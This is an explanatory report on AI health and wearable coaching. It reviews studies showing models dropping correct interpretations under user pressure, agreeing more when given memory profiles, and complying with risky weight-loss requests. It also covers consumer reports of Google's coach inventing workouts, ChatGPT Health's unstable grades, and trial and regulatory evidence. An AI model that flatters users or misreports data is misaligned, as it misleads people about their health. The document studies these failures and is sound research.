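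The diagnoses were less stable than those rates suggest. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about close beliefs, usually to something the patient hadn't suggested. It did so more often for a patient who only expressed doubt than for most patients who named a condition. A runner might therefore get a different reading of their data just by asking "Are you sure?" Some of the changes may have been improvements, since many of the cases are hard and the first diagnosis was often wrong.

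Most of the changes came after the first objection. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same pattern in other medical studies, but it also cites work on general conversation in which models gave in increasingly often as pressure continued. A test of a coach therefore needs at least one follow-up message, and several would be better.

Ping's and Manoranjan's teams studied false beliefs and did not use wearable data. But a runner with an upcoming race may pressure the coach without saying anything false.

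### Requests for rapid weight loss

Research on eating disorders comes closer to testing agreement with the user's goals, although it doesn't use wearable data either. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) built 11,712 prompts, each combining a statement about the user with a request. They tested small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, all from 2024.

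When users stated an innocent-sounding goal, such as eating clean, before making a risky request, such as asking for a very-low-calorie meal plan, the models complied fully in 84% to 100% of cases. A clinician on the team judged 45 of 63 sampled replies of this kind unsafe. When the user mentioned an eating disorder or gave a misleading reason for asking, full compliance with risky requests fell to between 3% and 30%. The models apparently reacted more to signs of illness than to the risk in the request. A wearable coach would rarely get an explicit sign of illness, but with a connected scale it could detect how fast the user was losing weight.

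Wang and colleagues tested three newer models (GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6) on 97 real questions from an eating disorder forum. They attached different short biographies to the same question, and another language model scored the safety of each reply out of 100. Mentioning an eating disorder raised the score by 10 to 14 points. Replies to users with a low body mass index scored higher than replies to users with a high one, by about 15 points for GLM-5.2 and Gemma 4 and by 25 points for Qwen 3.6.

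Some extra caution is justified when a user's weight is low, because losing more is more dangerous. But people of any size can have an eating disorder, and a heavier user who is losing weight dangerously fast could easily get encouragement instead of a warning. The true safety scores may also be lower, because in a check by one clinician, the automatic grader underestimated the risk in 18% of judgments and overestimated it in 7%. Each conversation was also only one question long, so no user insisted on the goal after a cautious reply.

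### Stored profiles and long conversations

An AI coach with memory may have months of a user's messages about a race. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They then gave five models ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and counted the replies that didn't suggest that person was at fault.

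| Change in uncritical replies, in percentage points | With a memory profile | With the full conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +33 | +2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +16 | +4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | No significant change | +25 |
| GPT-5.1 | No significant change | No significant change |

The profiles were short summaries of what the conversations revealed about each student. They came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and that instruction may explain part of the profiles' effect.

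Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated some of these influences. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement, each from an invented user, and tested 14 models. Placing the user's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Placing another person's profile there made little difference.

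Conversation length alone didn't increase agreement. About 32,000 tokens of unrelated science, mathematics and coding lowered the agreement rate by 1.5 points, whereas conversations with personal content raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points even without a profile. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. Its largest measured effect came when it was placed just before the message, as it would be if a wearable coach added "training for a marathon, hates rest days" to its instructions right before each morning's question.

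An assistant with memory can also come to treat a user's preference as evidence. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) presents a benchmark for assistants that save what users tell them, scoring whether agreement with a saved claim persists and deepens over three later questions. If the student says "I do fine on five hours" and the coach saves this as a fact, the coach may later dismiss signs of sleepiness. Saving "chose five hours until the thesis is due" would preserve the goal without treating the claim as true.

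Removing profiles altogether would make it harder to support people's goals. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) suggests using profiles to point out when a request conflicts with the user's own stored preferences. If the runner wrote in January that avoiding another stress fracture mattered more than any race, a coach could remind them of that now.

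### The user's word against the sensor

Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, gave four open models (4 to 35 billion parameters) simulated sensor data that contradicted the user. For example, the motion readings indicated walking, but the user claimed to be sitting at a desk. The models chose the user's answer in at least 89% of such cases.

The models probably looked extremely sycophantic because they couldn't read the motion data, which consisted of unexplained decimals. When the researchers suppressed the influence of the user's claim inside two of the models, accuracy rose only to between 22% and 28%, about the same as guessing among the four options.

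The results were different for 60 health cases with labeled values, such as a resting heart rate of 95 against a baseline of 65. The models followed the user in 0% to 15% of these cases and chose the answer supported by the sensor in 5% to 55%. In the rest, they picked an option that neither source supported. The low rate of following the user is encouraging, because wearable coaches usually receive labeled summaries. However, the users in these cases made false statements about their condition and didn't ask for help with a goal.

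There is very little direct evidence on sycophancy toward users' goals in wearable coaching. Published experiments that vary a user's goal while keeping the wearable data fixed are hard to find, as are tests of how a coach responds to a user who chooses to sleep five hours.

Studies with real users tend to collect ratings instead. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, had seven students talk to a coach about their own Apple Health data and rate its replies from one to five stars. They didn't measure sycophancy, but they used the ratings in a combined score for comparing coaching strategies, weighting them 0.6 for users with low health literacy and 0.3 for the others. If a coach were trained on such a score, satisfaction would count most for the users least able to notice a wrong interpretation.

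### How coaching rubrics can reward giving way

Single-turn benchmarks include no pressure from the user, so they can't show whether a coach would stand by its answer. Rating whole conversations helps only if the rubric covers this.

Suppose two coaches have each told the runner that last night's heart rate variability was unusually low, and the runner answers that they would really like to do the intervals. One coach replies, "You know your body best, and I love your commitment. A reading like that is normal variation, so let's stick with your plan." The other replies, "I can see how much this race matters to you. The reading is still low, so I'd start with an easy warm-up and decide after ten minutes." Both coaches acknowledge what the runner wants, but the first also changes its interpretation of the reading without any new evidence. The first would probably still score higher on using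 the user's feedback and on empowerment, which users and experts already rate differently. To catch the error, a rubric needs an item that compares the coach's interpretation before and after the runner's message.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed how such a rubric can affect training. They had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric penalized replies that "challenge the user's position", and one for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained copies of a small Llama model on the rubrics. Copies trained to emphasize 20 such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for copies trained to emphasize the opposite values. The effect is small, and the team had chosen values likely to produce it. Twenty randomly chosen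 values had mixed effects.

Supporters of motivational interviewing can reasonably reply that a coach can't draw out people's own reasons for change without working from their goals. Arguing often makes people defend what they already do, and a correct warning is useless if the runner stops reading. People are also more likely to follow a plan they helped to make. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) builds this view into an automatic grader, which counts arguing for change and giving unsolicited advice as departures from the method.

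*Bloom* (Jörke, Genç and colleagues, 2026), a four-week randomized study with 54 people, provides some support for this. People whose app included a motivational interviewing coach with access to Apple Watch data completed slightly more of their planned activities than people who had the same app without a language model, but they weren't clearly more active overall.

But the method doesn't require the coach to change its interpretation of the data. Giving advice with permission is one of the strategies Jörke and colleagues' coach can choose. It could ask, "Would you like to hear what worries me about this week's data?" and then, "What do you make of that?" The runner still decides, but with accurate information. Long and colleagues' grader scores empathy and the handling of talk for and against change, but has no separate score for accuracy. It would need one to distinguish this coach from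 a coach that changes its interpretation to agree with the runner.

Jörke and colleagues also added filters that check each reply for harm, including overexertion and support for unhealthy weight-loss goals. On 100 test examples from outside researchers, the filters caught about 96% of the harmful replies. But each example was a single exchange, so the test doesn't show whether the filters would detect a change in the coach's interpretation since the previous message.

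### The same data with opposite goals

A paired-goal test measures the problem directly. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies the same principle to language models in general by editing one part of a prompt and measuring how often the model's behavior changes.

Suppose a researcher has 200 two-week records from runners and sends each one to a coach twice, in separate conversations. One message is "My race is in three weeks, I feel the same as usual, and I want to train hard today." The other is identical, except that the runner wants to rest. Raters, who aren't told the runner's goal, record whether each reply says the data show signs of poor recovery. The results might look like this.

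| | Warns when the runner wants to rest | Doesn't warn when the runner wants to rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warns when the runner wants to train | 96 | 6 |
| Doesn't warn when the runner wants to train | 34 | 64 |

The conclusion flips for 40 of the 200 records, or 20%. Of these flips, 34 go the way the runner wants and 6 go the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. The goal lowers the share of warnings from 65% to 51%, a difference of 14 points with a margin of error of about 6. *Would this change your answer?* treats shifts of up to 15 points as no effect, which is too lenient when the conclusion concerns safety.

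A third version without a goal would show whether wanting to train suppresses warnings or wanting to rest produces unnecessary ones. The test also needs records with a known right answer, since a coach that always warns, or never does, would never flip. In a harder version, the coach interprets the data first, and the runner then repeats the goal over three messages without adding any facts. Both messages in the example describe the same feeling because "I feel great" would be a new fact and could justify a different interpretation.

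The recommendation needs a separate score because it can change for good reasons. Suppose the data and symptoms suggest a 10% chance that the runner is getting ill. If training hard while ill is again 20 times as bad as needlessly missing the session, the runner should rest, because 10% is above the threshold of about 5%. If an approaching race makes missing the session four times as bad, training while ill is only five times as bad as missing it, and the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%. The coach can then reasonably recommend the session, provided it still tells the runner that the chance of illness is 10%.

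The risk of harm also limits how far a goal can change the advice. If the user who lost 7 kg in four weeks has begun to faint, a stricter diet would be too dangerous, however soon the wedding is. A coach should first urge them to see a doctor, but can still help them feel well on the day.

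## Products in use and trials of their effects

Fitbit owners have been testing Google's Health Coach informally since it left preview in May 2026. Their records have gaps, their walks include stops for their dogs, and they complain publicly about bad advice.

### Google's Health Coach from June to November

In *I've been using Google Health's new AI Coach for a week*, published by TechRadar in early June, fitness editor Matt Evans called the coach the best health-focused AI assistant he had used. When he pasted in his notes from a gym session, the coach logged the exercises and weights correctly and suggested a session for other muscles later in the week. After he went for a short run, its feedback took into account that he had been ill and described the run as "a solid way to test your lungs after that cold."

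By the end of June, the same memory had become a nuisance. According to TechRadar's *Fitbit’s Gemini AI coach is giving users ‘unhinged’ fitness advice*, the coach kept bringing up Evans's cold. When he left his Fitbit off for a day, the coach told him that "yesterday was a full recovery day with minimal movement."

9to5Google's *Fitbit Air is a near-perfect fitness tracker* describes two weeks with the coach. The reviewer liked that the coach tried to fit a training plan around a bad sleep schedule. But it reported a six-mile run that never happened and based that day's advice on it, forgot a weightlifting session it had already commented on, and counted workouts from the wrong week. TechRadar reported other users' complaints in *‘Nonstop lies from the AI’* in August and *‘This is a neverending fight’* in September. The reported errors probably have several causes.

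| What users reported | Where the error probably arose |
| --- | --- |
| A day without the tracker described as full recovery | The coach, which treated missing data as rest |
| A couple of hours without the tracker recorded as sleep | The tracking software, before the coach saw the data |
| Mowing the lawn recorded as cycling, and still called a "ride" after the user corrected it | The tracking software first, then the coach |
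| Statistics on exercise form from a tracker that can't measure it | The coach |
| Far too many calories for eggs and too few for Greek yogurt | The food database, or the coach's use of it |
| A suggestion to walk without the dog in order to go faster | The coach, which treated speed as the purpose of the walk |

A better language model could fix the problem in the second row only by noticing that the tracker had recorded no heartbeat. The 9to5Google reviewer couldn't tell whether the chatbot or the app had added 15 minutes of kickboxing to the day, and thought it might not matter. It doesn't matter to a paying customer, but it does to anyone who wants to know whether a newer model would help.

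The suggestion about the dog is roughly the opposite of sycophancy. The user had already explained why the walks were slow, and the coach had said it understood, but its advice gave priority to its own measure of success over the user's reason for going out. Another parent got the same advice about a toddler.

Opinions remained mixed. Bhatia (2026), in *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love*, found the app much improved by August but thought that its AI remembered too much and gave users too little control over their data. In Tom's Guide's *Google Health gets a lot of hate*, a reviewer who has also used Apple Health and ChatGPT Health keeps coming back to Google's app. An Android Authority reviewer got so many messages about naps and climbed stairs that the important ones got lost and the reviewer almost stopped looking at the coach.

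Google has done more to change its AI coach than to reply to complaints about it. It hadn't answered TechRadar's questions about invented workouts when the site's August article appeared. By early September, an update let users hide the AI completely. An October update addressed problems with the coach's memory and customization, according to Stinson (2026), in *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike*.

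In November, skin temperature and heart rate variability readings disappeared from some Fitbit users' apps. Davies (2026) reports in *Google Health isn’t showing Fitbit users their daily vitals* that Google said it was looking into the problem. An outage like this is a natural test of how a coach handles missing data. Researchers could ask affected users for the advice they received during the outage and count how often it mentioned the missing readings.

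### What complaints leave out

These reports show that the errors happen, but not how often. If a coach sent two messages a day to each of a million users, and one message in 10,000 mentioned an invented workout, there would be 200 such errors a day, enough to produce a Reddit thread of angry complaints. At one message in 100, there would be 20,000 a day, and the thread might look much the same.

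The number of articles is also a poor guide, because they draw on each other. Stinson's article from 30 November quotes a Reddit user's complaint about "long walls of text" that TechRadar had already quoted in June. It also cites 9to5Google's early impressions of the coach. In May, Android Authority's *Google's AI-powered Health Coach is doing exactly what you feared it would* (2026) had retold an early hands-on report of phantom workouts, apparently by the same reviewer.

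Users are also more likely to complain about errors they can check. They know whether they ran six miles yesterday, but they usually can't tell whether their deep sleep fell because of their training or by chance, so an overconfident explanation can pass unnoticed. It is therefore unclear whether the invented workouts are most of the coach's errors or a small part of them.

Benefits are even harder to see. A runner who postpones a session on the coach's advice and stays healthy has no reason to post about it, and can't know what would have happened otherwise. Reviewers who test a product for a week or two can't observe such benefits either, and they tend to use it more intensively than ordinary customers do.

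### The same heart with four different grades

The journalist whose watch data received an F from ChatGPT Health gives a fuller account in a January 2026 column in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*. The data included 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. The journalist's doctor disagreed with the grade and said the risk of a heart attack was so low that insurance probably wouldn't pay for a further fitness test.

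After the columnist connected medical records, the grade rose to D. Asking the same question again produced grades from F to B, a wider range than the blog post by Thryve suggested and four of the five possible letter grades. Grades for one person's data varied almost as much as grades for different people could, so a single grade gave very little information about the columnist's heart.

Some of the variation came from differences in the information the model used. In some conversations it left out the columnist's age, gender or recent vital signs, and it didn't always use the blood tests it had access to. OpenAI said that it couldn't reproduce the large swings, that ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and that the company was working on more stable answers before a wider release. A slight difference in weighting doesn't easily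 explain a change from F to B, unless the grade was already close to arbitrary.

Anthropic's Claude was steadier, with grades from C to B−, and Anthropic also said that chatbots' answers naturally vary. But a consistent grade can still be based on poor evidence. Claude gave the columnist a D+ for VO2 max and gave too much weight to the watch's estimate, which tends to be too low. ChatGPT also relied heavily on that estimate, and it treated jumps in resting heart rate as a health signal even though they coincided with switches to new watches.

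Asking for a letter grade was part of the problem, because a letter grade can't show how uncertain these measurements are. A coach could have declined to give one, as both models declined to estimate the age at which the columnist might die. ChatGPT was more useful for narrower tasks, such as charting the data or showing how the columnist's activity had changed after having children. This fits the computed tests, in which strong models find and summarize numbers well.

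The column covers one person and a version of ChatGPT Health that was available only to people on a waiting list. OpenAI opened the feature to US users in July, so the grades may be more stable now. Researchers could easily check this by having 50 people each ask the same question ten times in separate conversations, then comparing the variation within each person's grades with the differences between people.

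### What 13,000 users added

Google had tried out an earlier chatbot, Fitbit Insights explorer, on a much larger group. It answered questions about people's own sleep, activity and heart data, and was available to paying Fitbit users in the US with Android phones from October 2024 to February 2025 (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025, *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models*).

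Before the release, Google tested the chatbot for safety and factual accuracy. Fifteen physicians and scientists looked for potentially harmful replies, and the team used prompts designed to provoke dangerous or offensive replies. Then 15,900 people enrolled, 13,300 tried the chatbot and 10,600 used it more than once.

The release revealed four problems that the earlier tests had missed:

- Users asked about kinds of Fitbit data that the chatbot couldn't use.
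- Many replies were obvious or repeated what the app already showed.
- People often didn't know what to ask.
- The chatbot forgot earlier conversations, so its replies didn't adapt to the user.

The third problem explains why a test with prepared questions isn't enough. Winslow and colleagues had written 385 realistic questions to evaluate the chatbot, but such questions can only test how it responds to someone who already has a question. The computed tests and exams described earlier have the same limitation.

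The evaluation was less thorough than the number of users suggests. The analysis of what people liked and disliked draws on 383 survey responses, 20 diaries and 30 interviews, which came from at most about 3% of those who tried the chatbot. Satisfied or annoyed users may have been more likely to respond. The results section also doesn't report how often the chatbot made a factual error or gave harmful advice during those five months.

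Google kept the questions and replies with identifying details removed, so it could have estimated the rate of harmful replies by having clinicians rate a random sample of 1,000. If none were harmful, the true rate would very likely be below 0.3%, by a standard rule that divides three by the sample size. This would be better evidence of safety than a count of users, though it would miss advice that becomes harmful only because of something the user didn't mention.

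The team studied how to make such ratings more consistent. Raters who had only written guidelines reached a median agreement of 0.22 on Krippendorff's alpha, and those who also practiced on examples with immediate feedback reached 0.80. In a separate experiment, however, raters with guidelines alone reached 0.75, compared with 0.05 for raters without them. Agreement evidently depends heavily on the raters and the questions, and raters who have learned the same standard can also all miss problems it doesn't cover.

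Google then built an expanded version called Ask Coach, which remembered conversations as short summaries such as "Likes bananas." It replaced old memories that conflicted with new ones and filtered out those past a reasonable expiration date. Winslow and colleagues report that the memory performed well in tests. But knowing when a statement stops being relevant is harder than summarizing it correctly. Users of the 2026 Health Coach, which also has a field called Ask Coach, complained that it asked how a cruise was going before the cruise had begun, and that it asked about Evans's cold.

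### Did people become more active?

To establish whether a coach improves health, researchers need to compare people who have the coach with similar people who don't. Complaints and satisfaction surveys can't replace this comparison, and few studies in this field were designed to make it. Cosentino and colleagues had experts grade written advice, and the users in Xu and Heydari's study played characters in short conversations, so neither study measured changes in habits or health.

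Bloom, an app with an AI coach, is one of the exceptions. Jörke and colleagues randomly assigned 26 people to Bloom and 28 to a version with no language model. Both versions had weekly plans, activity tracking, reminders and a garden on the phone's lock screen that grew as people exercised. The researchers compared four weeks of activity data from each participant's Apple Watch with data from the previous three months.

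| Daily steps | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Increase from the previous three months, everyone | +1,680 | ±600 |
| Increase with the coach compared with the increase without it | −692 | ±850 |
| Weekly trend with the coach compared with the trend without it | +229 | ±270 |

The app without a coach did better in the second row and the app with a coach did better in the third, but both differences could be due to chance. People without the coach seemed to start more strongly and then slow down. If the trends are real, the coach's group would close the 692-step gap in about three weeks by gaining 229 steps a week on the other group. The study ended too soon to show whether the coach's group would then have pulled ahead.

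Other results from the same study look more favorable to the coach. The share of people who got the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 31% to 74% with the coach and from 41% to 71% without it. The group with the coach gained more, but it started lower, and in groups this small a few people can account for the difference.

The increase in both groups is encouraging but hard to attribute to the app. The study took place in May and June, so the comparison period included colder months. Most participants already intended to become more active, and the researchers paid them $126 to $250, interviewed them and sent them regular surveys. A third group with only the payments and surveys would have shown how much of the increase came from the app.

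The coach had clearer effects on how people felt and how they used the app. Participants with the coach spent 5.6 times as long in the app and rated its advice higher. Their belief that their activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 points in the other group. Jörke and colleagues didn't test these differences for statistical significance. They suggest that such changes in attitude could lead to lasting habits, but four weeks is too short to find out. For now, the study is a reason not to treat time in an app as a sign that the app works.

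Interviews suggest why the coach may not have increased activity. One participant said it accepted whatever they proposed and never pushed them to do more. Another felt it was talking them out of exercising by offering easier options. Others valued this flexibility, including a person with foot problems who could adapt the plan to what they were able to do.

A larger trial could settle the main question. An extra 500 steps a day would be worthwhile, since research has linked increases of that size to better heart health. In the Bloom trial, the standard error of the difference between the groups was 432 steps. An 80% chance of detecting a 500-step difference would require a standard error of about 500/2.8, or 179 steps. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of participants, the trial would need (432/179)² × 54, or roughly 315 people. Jörke and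 colleagues also estimated that it would need hundreds.

Bloom's comparison group had no chatbot, so even a successful trial with that design wouldn't show that the wearable data helped. Any benefit could come from the conversation alone. To test whether the data helps, a trial would need another group whose coach is equally friendly but has no access to the person's data.

### Measuring sleep with the device that gives the advice

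HealthGuru, the sleep chatbot whose conversations three experts reviewed, used data from Oura rings. *Uncertainty-aware federated temporal learning with explainable LLM-based coaching* summarizes an eight-week study in which people's sleep duration and motivation improved. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the improvements, so readers can't tell from it whether they were large enough to matter.

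Longer sleep is a more relevant result than a high rating, but devices can measure it wrongly. Advice to go to bed earlier might lead someone to spend 30 more minutes lying awake. If their ring mistakes half of that time for sleep, as many wrist devices do, it will record 15 extra minutes of sleep that never happened. A comparison group wouldn't remove this error if its members got different advice about bedtime. Researchers could check for it by asking people how rested they feel and by testing some of them in a sleep laboratory before and after the advice.

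The same paper mentions a 16-week case study that found GPT-4's fitness coaching comparable to that of human experts in personalization and safety. A program can score well on both without improving anyone's fitness.

### Preferring a message isn't acting on it

Researchers at Stanford tested coaching messages on a much larger group than Bloom's. Mantena, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching*, trained a Llama 3 model on 3,268 messages written by human experts. The resulting model, MHC-Coach, writes short texts that encourage exercise and are matched to a person's "stage of change," which ranges from not considering exercise to having exercised regularly for some time.

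The team showed 632 people pairs of messages, one by the model and one by an expert, and asked which they preferred. When the messages matched the person's stage, 68.0% preferred the model's. Two behavioral scientists who didn't know the source of each message also rated the model's messages as more effective, giving them 4.4 out of 5 compared with 2.8 for the expert's.

The paper calls this a test of efficacy, but it didn't measure whether anyone exercised more. The participants were also unusual. Only about 1% of the 62,616 heart health app users the team emailed took part, and half of the participants were already in the final stage and needed less persuasion than most.

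The benefit of matching messages to the stage is also uncertain. When people compared general messages not matched to any stage, 85.4% preferred the model's, a higher share than for the stage-matched messages. People may therefore have liked the model's style rather than the matching. The two comparisons used different messages, so the higher share doesn't show that matching made the messages worse.

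Members of the same research group had already measured behavior in a randomized trial with the app, which sent people different kinds of notifications for seven days at a time. Notifications tailored to a person's usual activity level raised daily steps more than the others. Human experts wrote the messages in advance. Repeating the trial with half of the messages written by MHC-Coach would show whether the preferred messages also get people to walk more.

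In the Bloom study, people rated the advice from the app with an AI coach more highly but weren't clearly more active. Simpler technology already works. Mantena and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which digital programs with personalized feedback and notifications raised activity by an average of 1,850 steps a day. An AI coach has to improve on that to justify a subscription on health grounds, although some people may reasonably pay for one because they enjoy it.

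### What US rules require

A company can sell an AI wellness coach in the United States without first proving that it improves health. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle isn't a medical device if it is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, therefore doesn't require a trial before such software is sold.

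A product's category depends largely on what the company says it is for. Google says on its support page that the Health Coach "isn't intended to diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any medical condition" and that nobody should rely on it for any medical purpose. In its launch announcement, Google invites new users to tell the coach about any injuries they are managing. This can be consistent with the disclaimer, since a coach that knows about a bad knee can suggest swimming without treating the knee. But a user who asks whether the pain is serious may not notice that they have moved from fitness advice to medical advice.

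Boxall (2026) notes in *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026, but I don't trust* that the FDA issued new guidance for wearables in January 2026. That month, FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the agency's job was to "get out of the way as a regulator" to promote innovation in AI. He made an exception for products that make medical or clinical claims without FDA review. OpenAI and Anthropic maintain that their chatbots only provide information.

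The Federal Trade Commission requires companies to have scientific evidence for the health claims they advertise. A company that promised an extra half hour of sleep a night would need studies to support it. Google's announcement promises "a coach that actually knows you," which is much harder to test. The requirement applies to advertising claims, so it doesn't set an acceptable rate of invented workouts or bad recommendations.

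Disclaimers leave users to check the advice with a professional. Boxall tried this over a month of medical appointments, bringing readings from several devices. The doctors, nurses and paramedics all said such devices weren't very reliable, and they did their own tests. They were probably right to, but someone who takes a worrying message from a coach to a doctor may get no help interpreting it.

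Companies could publish more than the law requires. Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* describes an evaluation with over a million human annotations, which shows how much checking Google did. A customer deciding whether to trust the coach would learn more from the share of replies that the annotators marked as wrong or harmful, especially for days with data missing because the watch was charging.
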